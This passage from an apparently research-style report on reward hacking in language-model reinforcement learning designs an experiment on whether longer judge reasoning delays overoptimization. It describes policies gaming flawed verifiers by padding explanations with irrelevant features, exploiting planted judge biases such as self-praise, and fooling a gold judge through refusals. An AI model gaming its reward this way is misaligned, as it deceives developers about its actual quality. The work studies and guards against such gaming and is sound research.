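Mahmoud and colleagues also estimated the position of the peak without a judge. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the criteria were removed from the prompt. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The method is a useful check on where a peak lies, but it can't detect flaws that the criteria don't cover.

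Human ratings come closest to measuring what developers care about, but they cost too much to use for every curve. A run with 47 snapshots and 200 comparisons per snapshot needs 9,400 comparisons, which would cost at least $9,400 at the price Lambert gives. Raters can also miss mistakes, such as a false medical claim in a fluent answer. Human ratings are more useful for checking a few points on a curve plotted from a model's ratings.

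### An exact checker for explanations

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a task in which a program can grade the reasons in an explanation as well as its conclusion. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. Each case has ten features, including the user's role and the destination. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to work through them all.

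For each case, the program finds every minimal set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a rule blocks all messages that contain passwords and go to a public website. Those two facts settle the decision, and the sender's job title is irrelevant.

The program then computes two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one of the minimal sets. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one set that the explanation cites. The true reward is

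2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against seven kinds of flawed verifier, while the exact checker scored every training sample without affecting the reward. They also scored the starting and final models on 96 new cases. The starting model had a true reward of 0.731. The table shows the results for four of the flawed verifiers and the exact checker.

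| Training verifier | Final true reward | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker (average of two runs) | 0.871 | Gave better reasons |
| Language model that lists the cited features | 0.865 | Improved about as much |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | Received almost no learning signal |
| Rewards recall only | 0.692 | Added irrelevant features |
| Rewards citing enough to settle the decision | 0.667 | Added irrelevant features |

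In the last run, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 although the true reward had fallen. The policy had learned to cite more features, because listing nearly all of them always determines the decision. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, while the explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, so a length check would have missed the padding.

The good result with the language model doesn't show that judges in general are safe. The model only listed the features an explanation cited, and a program then computed the reward. It never judged an answer as a whole, and the result comes from only one policy trained against it.

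Before training any policies, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two test explanations. The verifier that checked only the decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the one that rewarded citing enough did so 20.8% of the time. These errors did more damage when the verifier tended to overrate explanations than when it underrated them. A researcher could run the same test on a thinking judge at several thinking budgets before training a policy.

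The damage varied widely between set-ups. In the original runs, the verifier that rewarded citing enough lowered the policy's true reward by about 0.22 compared with exact training. In ten more runs with different software, some with a second model, it always lowered true reward, but only by between 0.02 and 0.10. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but the tests supported none of them.

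This kind of gold standard takes little compute, since a typical run took about 75 minutes on a laptop. But an exact calculation can still measure the wrong thing. A padded policy tested on 80 cases from real access rules cited nearly every feature and got the highest average true reward of the six models, though its lead was within the margin of error. The score also doesn't measure whether a person would find the explanation clear.

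### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers can also add a known flaw to a judge and watch for the policy to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL for this purpose. Its proxy reward is

proxy = clean score + αb.

A judge gives the answer a clean score from 0 to 1 by checking it against a list of criteria. This score also serves as the gold reward. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a planted feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. The bonus size, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments.

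Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each of four planted biases on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions. The model exploited the bias in six of them. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which both the gap between proxy and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature favored by the bias had passed set thresholds, rather than judging it by eye. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

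Exploitation began as early as step 68, for polite or reassuring closing phrases in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. It tended to begin sooner when the planted feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. In the two runs without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to learn from the bonus.

The clean score is not an independent gold standard, because it is part of the reward. If the clean judge has a flaw of its own, the policy can exploit it too, and the gold reward will rise. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 points in training by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. This agreement makes a large unnoticed flaw less likely but doesn't rule one out.

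CHERRL in its current form can't test the effect of more evaluator thinking. The second judge detects the feature separately, so no amount of reasoning by the clean judge can remove the bonus. More reasoning by the second judge would probably just make it better at detecting the feature.

A thinking experiment needs the bias inside the judge that thinks. Researchers could train a judge on marks that are too high whenever an answer has the feature, then instruct it to ignore that feature. Before training a policy, they would take pairs of answers that differ only in the feature and measure the remaining bias at each thinking budget t:

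B(t) = average of [score with the feature − score without it].

If B is 0.5 when the judge answers at once and 0.15 when it reasons for 1,000 tokens first, the reasoning has removed 70% of the bias. The reasoning traces would show whether the judge mentioned the feature, but only a change in the score would show that noticing it made a difference.

Wang and colleagues' other runs suggest how much this might help. In medical runs that rewarded a stock closing phrase, cutting the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed exploitation from step 70 to step 133. In instruction-following runs that rewarded a particular format, the same cut delayed it only from step 262 to step 316. If these runs are a guide, thinking that removes most of a bias would delay exploitation but not prevent it.

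Even if thinking helps a judge catch one planted flaw, it may not help with others. A judge may easily learn to discount a stock phrase and still accept a false medical claim. An experiment should therefore include at least one flaw that the judge could notice by rereading the answer and at least one that it could detect only with outside knowledge.

### Auditing the gold curve

If a language model supplies the gold reward, researchers should check it against a standard that played no part in training the judges or the policies. Wang and colleagues' audit of their planted features is a useful example. They took 120 answers from four runs, with equal numbers from before, around and after the start of exploitation. They shuffled the answers and hid the training step and the reward. Five people then rated how strongly each answer showed the planted feature. For every answer, at least three of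 the five gave the same rating.

However, the raters were the researchers themselves, and they knew which feature to look for. In an ordinary experiment, nobody knows in advance how the policy will exploit the reward model, so outside auditors should judge the quality of the whole answer.

An audit of a thinking experiment could use 200 new prompts and three snapshots from each run: one well before the gold peak, one at the peak and one at the end. If gold reward never peaks, the middle snapshot should come from just before its steepest rise, since a sudden rise can mean that the policy has found a trick. Auditors would make two kinds of comparison for each prompt, without knowing which snapshot or judge an answer came from:

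- **Between snapshots:** the early answer against the peak answer, and the peak answer against the final one.
- **Within a snapshot:** two answers from the same snapshot, at each of the three points.

That makes five comparisons per prompt, or 1,000 per run. Auditors should also read a batch of answers to different prompts together to catch repetition like the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

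The researchers should decide before training which results would void the gold curve. One reasonable rule is to void it in either of these cases:

- The auditors and the gold judge rank two snapshots in opposite orders, and the 95% interval for the auditors' preference excludes an even split.
- The gold judge's agreement with the auditors within snapshots falls by ten points or more from the first snapshot to a later one.

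With 200 comparisons per snapshot, a fall in agreement from 80% to 70% is a little over twice its standard error, so a smaller audit could easily miss it. An inconclusive audit needs more ratings and doesn't count as a pass. The first rule alone would probably have caught the refusals in Liu and colleagues' paper.

The gold judge can also favour one thinking budget without failing either test. Suppose its agreement with the auditors falls by eight points in the large-budget run and stays level in the small-budget run. Both curves pass, but part of the difference between them may come from the gold judge's mistakes. The researchers should also limit how much the change in agreement can differ between the runs, and they need about twice as many comparisons to measure that difference with the same precision. If a curve fails, they can rescore the saved answers with another standard instead of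 repeating the training.

### One exact task and one open-ended task

No single gold standard is both exact and close to what people want, so an experiment on thinking budgets should use two tasks. Competition mathematics is a good exact task. Kenton and colleagues have shown that accuracy peaks and then falls when a policy trains against a language-model judge, so the experiment can test whether more thinking delays the fall. The access-rule task is cheaper, but the one language-model judge tested there did no measurable harm.

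In mathematics, the gold standard would be a program that compares final answers with known solutions that the training judge never sees. The program can't catch bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, or measure tone, clarity or padding. A judge can often solve a math problem itself, so thinking may help more here than on essays.

Everyday requests for advice and writing would cover more of these qualities. A panel of judges from different model families than the training judges could provide the scores for the curve, and human raters could audit the panel's scores at some snapshots. This would still miss errors that both the panel and the raters overlook, as well as brief problems between the audited snapshots.

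If thinking delays the peak only in mathematics, its benefit probably depends on the judge being able to work out the answer. If it delays the peak only on the open-ended task, the first explanation to rule out is that the judge and the panel share a weakness, and the human ratings should count for more than the panel's curve.

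## How should the experiment be run?

No study so far has trained policies against one fixed judge while changing only how long the judge could think. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they trained a separate judge on different traces for each level of effort. The design below, which no laboratory has run, would test the question directly. It includes most of its parts because an earlier study lacked them.

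### One judge at five budgets

In the main comparison, the laboratory trains one judge, freezes its weights and trains policies against it with the judge's thinking budget set to 0, 256, 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 tokens. All runs use the same judge instructions, number of verdicts per answer, starting policy weights, training algorithm and gold standard.

The experiment could use a judge with 4 billion parameters and a policy with 8 billion. When Raychev and colleagues paired those sizes, gold reward peaked near step 130 with the thinking judge and near step 450 with the answer-only judge, so an affordable run should be long enough to reach both peaks. A small judge also leaves room for larger answer-only judges as controls.

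The judge first learns to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, because Liu and colleagues' thinking judges failed without this training. The stronger model must not contribute to the gold standard. The laboratory should start with competition mathematics and then repeat the experiment on everyday requests.

### Why not just cut a thinking judge short?

If the 256-token arm is simply an ordinary reasoning model stopped after 256 tokens, many of its responses may be cut off before they are finished. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve school arithmetic problems with a cap on its total output. At 256 tokens, it solved 87.5% of the problems with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on, when 98.6% of its responses hit the cap.

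At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. For the unfinished ones, the researchers searched the text for a likely answer, which was right 31.8% of the time. If F is the share of responses that finish, then

accuracy = F × 99.0% + (1 − F) × 31.8%,

which gives the 56.9% they observed. Thinking only drew level with not thinking at 2,048 tokens.

A judge cut off in this way would do very badly at 256 tokens and improve quickly as the budget grew, even if its reasoning didn't improve its judgment, because the extra tokens would let it finish. Some models can't be tested at low budgets at all. For judges that always think, Laddha and colleagues used only an 8,192-token limit, because a ten-token limit ran out before any verdict appeared.

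Larger thinking budgets reduce errors from cut-off thoughts but don't eliminate them. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a model with a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens made 12 errors on a decision benchmark, and 11 of them came from thoughts that hit the limit.

### Training the judge to stop anywhere

The judge therefore has to learn to give a sensible verdict from an unfinished thought. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for models that solve maths problems. The model writes a full thought of up to 8,000 tokens. The training code cuts that thought at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the model writes four short answers from each cut. Each answer has a separate allowance of 128 tokens, so a long thought can't use up the space for it. Training reinforces thoughts that lead to correct answers at every cut, and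 trains the answering step on unfinished thoughts as well as finished ones.

The resulting model did better at every budget than one trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Liu and colleagues used. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs, less than 10% longer than with ordinary GRPO.

To adapt this to judging, the laboratory would cut off each thought at the experiment's five budgets and reward the judge for marks close to the correct ones. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticizes the original method because what the model learns about answering doesn't improve its thinking. This matters less here because the judge only needs to be competent at every budget.

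Before training any policy, the laboratory should confirm that the judge's rate of agreement with the gold standard at zero thinking tokens is within about two percentage points of the rate for an answer-only judge of the same size trained on the same labels. The judge should also give a valid verdict at least 99% of the time at every budget. If it fails either check, the low-budget arms start at a disadvantage unrelated to thinking.

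### Enforcing the budget

The software that runs the judge enforces the limit. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a program counts the tokens written since thinking began and, at the limit, allows the model to produce only the end-of-thinking token. The judge then gives a score, and its expected value is the reward.

The zero-token arm could switch thinking off or use thinking mode with an empty thought. For some models, the two prompts differ slightly. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested such models on questions about images and video, and they were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with an empty thought than with thinking switched off. Every arm should therefore use the thinking prompt, and the judge's training should include empty thoughts.

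The judge's instructions shouldn't mention the thinking limit. A judge that reads "your thinking is limited to 256 tokens" may reason differently from the start, so the arms would differ in more than how long the judge thinks. Some developers tell their models the limit, so a lab could test that version separately.

A budget also only sets a maximum. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. If the judge behaves like that, the three largest budgets are effectively the same arm. The laboratory should record the tokens used for every verdict and drop the 16,384 arm if few thoughts run past 4,096 tokens. Some probably will. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), about a third of one small model's thoughts were unfinished at 4,096 tokens when it was trained without a length penalty.

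The main arms should let the judge stop thinking when it is ready. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes forcing models to think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever they try to stop early. Extra tokens at first improved the models' accuracy on maths problems, but lowered it beyond about 12,000 tokens. That decline may come partly from making models continue after they have finished, which is different from letting them think for longer.

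The experiment needs a rule for any verdicts that are still missing. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) points out that a judge that runs out of tokens hasn't rejected the answer, although scoring software often records a rejection. Its remedy is to count these cases and recompute the results as if they had all been approvals, which bounds their effect. Scoring missing verdicts as zero during training would also teach the policy to write answers that are quick to judge, so it is safer to leave answers without verdicts out of the update.

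### Controls

Instead of having the judge think longer, a developer could use the same number of tokens on repeated verdicts. One control therefore averages sixteen verdicts of 256 tokens each, to match one verdict of 4,096. If the peak moves just as far, the benefit comes from averaging out random error rather than from longer reasoning. The repeated verdicts have to include some thinking, because without it the expected score comes straight from the judge's probabilities and is the same every time, so averaging would change nothing.

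The extra computation could also go to a larger judge. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the judge's size, whether the judge reads the token or writes it. Suppose the prompt, answer and instructions total 1,500 tokens. A judge with 4 billion parameters that writes another 4,096 tokens processes 5,596, or 3.7 times as many as an answer-only judge of the same size. The equal-compute control is therefore an answer-only judge with about 15 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found that larger answer-only judges delay the decline, so thinking has to delay it longer than this control does to justify the extra computation. Writing tokens one at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than reading them together, so the laboratory should record running time too.

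Thinking may also help only because it makes the judge more accurate, in which case an equally accurate judge that doesn't think would help as much. To test this, the laboratory needs an answer-only judge whose static agreement is within a point of the thinking judge's at 4,096 tokens. Such a judge shouldn't be hard to find. When Laddha and colleagues' judges checked solutions against a reference answer, Qwen3-4B was right 87.8% of the time with up to 8,192 tokens and 87.6% with ten, and Qwen3-8B was right 89.0% of the time with ten. The laboratory can also save versions of a judge during its training and choose one with the right agreement. It should measure agreement on the starting policy's own answers and also match the rate of wrongly accepted answers, since those do the most damage. If the 15-billion-parameter judge meets these requirements, the same runs can serve as both controls.

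The arms may also differ in how fast they teach the policy, because the spread of a judge's rewards affects learning speed. The control for this gives the rewards equal variance, but GRPO complicates it. In its usual form, GRPO turns the reward r of each answer into an advantage,

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where the group is the set of answers to one prompt. The division already gives every group the same spread.

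The main runs should therefore use r − group mean alone, so that differences in spread affect training. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) also drops the division, but because it biases training by length and difficulty. The equal-variance control then restores the division. Multiplying all of an arm's rewards by one constant wouldn't be enough, because Adam, the usual optimizer, largely ignores the overall scale, as Gao and colleagues note. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward provide no training signal in either version, so the laboratory should count them in each arm.

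Trace distillation needs its own control because Liu and colleagues' results could reflect what their judges copied rather than how long they reasoned. The laboratory trains a second judge on the same labels without the traces, then runs both judges at 0 and 4,096 reasoning tokens. In mathematics, the gold standard is a program with no reasoning to copy, so the distilled judge can't gain an advantage by sharing the gold standard's blind spots. Running the distilled judge at zero tokens also fills a gap in Ye and Benton's study, which had no judge that learned from critiques but scored answers immediately.

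Finally, thinking might help only against weak policies. The laboratory should repeat the 0 and 4,096 arms with a policy smaller than the judge, say 1.7 billion parameters. Existing results on policy size conflict. Gao and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on the KL distance of the peak, but under Raychev and colleagues' thinking judge, larger policies peaked much earlier. In Wang's experiments, the effect depended on which threshold defined onset. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the larger policy reached the higher threshold about twice as fast as the smaller one, but both reached the lower one at about the same time.

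### Best-of-n first

Before any reinforcement learning, the laboratory samples 1,000 answers to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy, and the judge scores every answer at every budget. The resulting 2.5 million verdicts are enough to plot each curve out to about 5.9 nats. The judges in the control conditions can score the same answers.

The judge can write one thought of up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and the software can read its verdict at each of the five budgets, which reduces the number of thoughts from 2.5 million to 500,000. *ThinkJev* (2026) shows that reading out a verdict partway through a long thought gives the same result as a separate run with that budget, as long as the random draws are the same and the model has no information about the limit.

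It also makes the comparison fairer, because the verdicts at 1,024 and 4,096 tokens come from the same reasoning trace. The drawback is that an unlucky start to a trace affects the verdicts at every budget. Having the judge reason from scratch about a tenth of the answers would show how much the traces vary. To compute error bars, the laboratory should resample prompts rather than individual answers, since answers to the same prompt share its difficulty.

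These curves help the laboratory decide which reinforcement learning runs are worth paying for. If the 4,096 and 16,384 curves coincide, the laboratory can drop the larger budget. If every curve is still rising at 1,000 samples, it should run the training anyway, because a policy in training can produce answers that no pool of this size would contain.

### Then reinforcement learning

The training runs use GRPO without a KL penalty because Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like early stopping, which would hide the part of the curve where overoptimization appears. Every arm uses the same set of at least three random seeds, with one run per seed.

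The laboratory samples answers to 1,000 held-out prompts every 20 steps and records the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL distance in nats per answer. It should keep the raw KL values, since Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed ones, which they couldn't rely on. It should also measure KL on sampled answers from the first run. Wang measured it only on the policy's most probable answers in the first eight runs, which ruled out some later comparisons.

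All runs should continue to the same KL distance, set well beyond where the gold reward peaked in a pilot, or to a fixed maximum number of steps. No run should end early, even if its gold curve seems to have peaked.

Two more runs should train directly on the gold reward, as some of Wang's did. Without them, a flat gold curve could result from either a bad judge or a poor training set-up.

Three seeds measure variation in policy training but not in judge training. In Raychev and colleagues' study, each format had its own judge, so chance differences in judge training could have favoured one format. Here all five budgets share one judge, which removes that problem, but the result might still be specific to that judge. A laboratory with spare computing power should train a second judge and repeat two of the arms with it.

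### Endpoints fixed in advance

Wang wrote a specification for each stage of the study, recorded its digital fingerprint before the runs began, and listed every later deviation. One deviation shows why saving everything matters. Wang's first rule for marking answers required a particular format, so when some policies stopped using that format, it marked their correct answers wrong. Wang could fix this only because the runs had saved the policies' answers.

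The main endpoint is the position of the gold peak, measured as d, the square root of the KL distance. The main comparison is between 4,096 and 0 tokens, and the other budgets show whether there is a trend. The other endpoints are:

- the peak's position in training steps
- the height of the peak
- the coefficients α and β, fitted with Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning
- the loss of gold reward from the peak to the end of the run

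The laboratory should count a peak only if gold reward then stays at least two standard errors below its maximum for three snapshots in a row. The highest of sixty noisy snapshots will usually have scored well partly by luck, so the laboratory should locate the peak using half of the held-out prompts and measure its height on the other half.

The loss from peak to end also depends on how much of the run remains after the peak, so the laboratory should also report the loss at a fixed point beyond the peak, such as 1.25 times the peak's d.

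The specification should say that the laboratory will report only the observed peaks and losses if the formula doesn't fit, as with the late jump in gold reward under Liu and colleagues' best judges.

### Runs that never peak

If more evaluator thinking delays overoptimization long enough, some runs will end before gold reward falls. Leaving those runs out would discard the best results, and treating the last snapshot as the peak would underestimate the delay. Statisticians call these runs *right-censored*, meaning that the peak comes at an unknown point after the run ends.

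Wang had the same problem measuring onset, the step at which a policy learns to fool its judge. Of four runs with the smallest policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, one reached onset at step 119, and the other three ended at steps 150, 150 and 250 without reaching it. Keeping only the run that reached onset would give an estimate of 119. Treating the endpoints as onsets would give a geometric mean of 161. Wang's model, which treats the three missing onsets as later than the ends of their runs, gives 192.

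The same model works for peaks. Let y be the logarithm of d at the peak, or at the end of the run if there was no peak. Each arm has its own mean μ, all arms share a spread σ, and z = (y − μ)/σ. The log-likelihood is

Σ [log φ(z) − log σ] over runs with a peak + Σ log[1 − Φ(z)] over runs without one,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. A run with a peak pulls μ towards that peak. A run without one only makes values of μ below its endpoint less likely. If no run in an arm peaks, the data give a lower limit for μ and no upper limit, and the laboratory should report it that way.

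Treating runs that end before their peak as censored works only if the reason a run ended is unrelated to where its peak would have been, so all runs need the same stopping rule. Runs in which gold reward falls from the start peaked before the first snapshot and should be counted separately. The gold standard has to be audited before this analysis, because a run whose policy has fooled the gold judge isn't censored. Without the audit, the analysis would treat Liu and colleagues' refusing policy as having a very late peak.

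We can also use the model to estimate how large a difference three seeds would detect. Wang's estimate of σ was about 0.22. If d grows in proportion to training steps and peaks vary as much as Wang's onsets did, the 95% interval for the ratio of d between two arms would extend by a factor of about 1.4 in each direction. Three seeds would therefore clearly show a doubling of d but not a 20% increase. Peaks may vary more than onsets, though, because they are flat on top.

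### What it would cost

Liu and colleagues used 64 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours per run, or 7,680 GPU-hours. Testing five thinking budgets with three seeds each would take fifteen such runs, or about 115,000 GPU-hours, not counting the extra compute for longer thinking.

Half of those GPUs trained the policy and half ran the judge, whose traces averaged 982 tokens at high effort. If the judge's compute grows in proportion to the tokens it generates, and it always uses its full thinking budget, each run needs roughly the following compute.

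| Thinking budget | GPU-hours for the judge | GPU-hours for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Few | 3,800 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| 1,024 | 4,000 | 7,800 |
| 4,096 | 16,000 | 19,900 |
| 16,384 | 64,000 | 67,900 |

Three seeds at every budget would then take about 313,000 GPU-hours, nearly two-thirds of them at the largest budget. If the judge usually stops thinking before it reaches the limit, so that its thoughts at the two largest budgets average only 2,000 tokens, the total would fall to about 120,000 GPU-hours. Newer GPUs would need fewer hours.

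The controls add 27 runs if each has three seeds: three runs each for the averaged verdicts, the larger judge and the matched judge, and six each for equal variance, distillation and policy size. At 7,680 GPU-hours per run, they add about 207,000 GPU-hours. Repeating the whole experiment on a second task would double the total compute.

Few laboratories would commit that much at the outset, and they don't need to. A small pilot could first settle the learning rate and the spacing of the snapshots. Wang's whole study, with 46 training runs, took about 67 A100-hours, because its policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and its judges answered without thinking first. A pilot on that scale with thinking judges would take more compute, but still far less than the full experiment.

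The best-of-n experiment comes next. Liu and colleagues' judges produced roughly 300,000 tokens per GPU-hour, assuming 1,024 verdicts per step. At that rate, 500,000 thoughts would take about 1,600 GPU-hours if they average 1,000 tokens, and about 26,000 GPU-hours if they all run to 16,384 tokens. Both estimates are probably too high, because those GPUs must have spent some time waiting for the policy.

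The laboratory can then train policies at only the 0- and 4,096-token budgets, with three seeds each, for at most about 71,000 GPU-hours. If the peaks differ, it should run the controls that could explain the difference before training at the other budgets. If they don't, adding seeds is a better use of compute, since three are barely enough to support a claim that thinking makes no difference.

### From result to conclusion

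Before it sees any results, the laboratory should also agree on what each outcome would mean. In the table, "later" and "earlier" describe larger thinking budgets relative to smaller ones and are measured in KL distance unless otherwise noted.

| Result | Conclusion | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Later peak, lower β | Thinking makes the judge harder to exploit and delays overoptimization | If the answer-only judge with matched agreement peaks as late, accuracy explains the delay and thinking is only one way to get it |
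| Later peak, higher α only | The judge ranks ordinary answers better, which delays the peak, but its resistance to exploitation is unchanged | If averaged short verdicts do as well, the benefit is less random error |
| Later in steps but not in KL distance | The policy learns more slowly and gains no extra room to optimize | If the delay disappears with equal reward variance, the spread of the rewards caused it |
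| No change, with an interval narrow enough to rule out a useful delay | The mistakes that cause the decline survive longer thinking | If the peak is higher, thinking still improves the policy without delaying the decline |
| Earlier peak | Thinking gives the policy more to exploit | If only the larger policy peaks earlier, stronger policies may be misleading the judge's reasoning |
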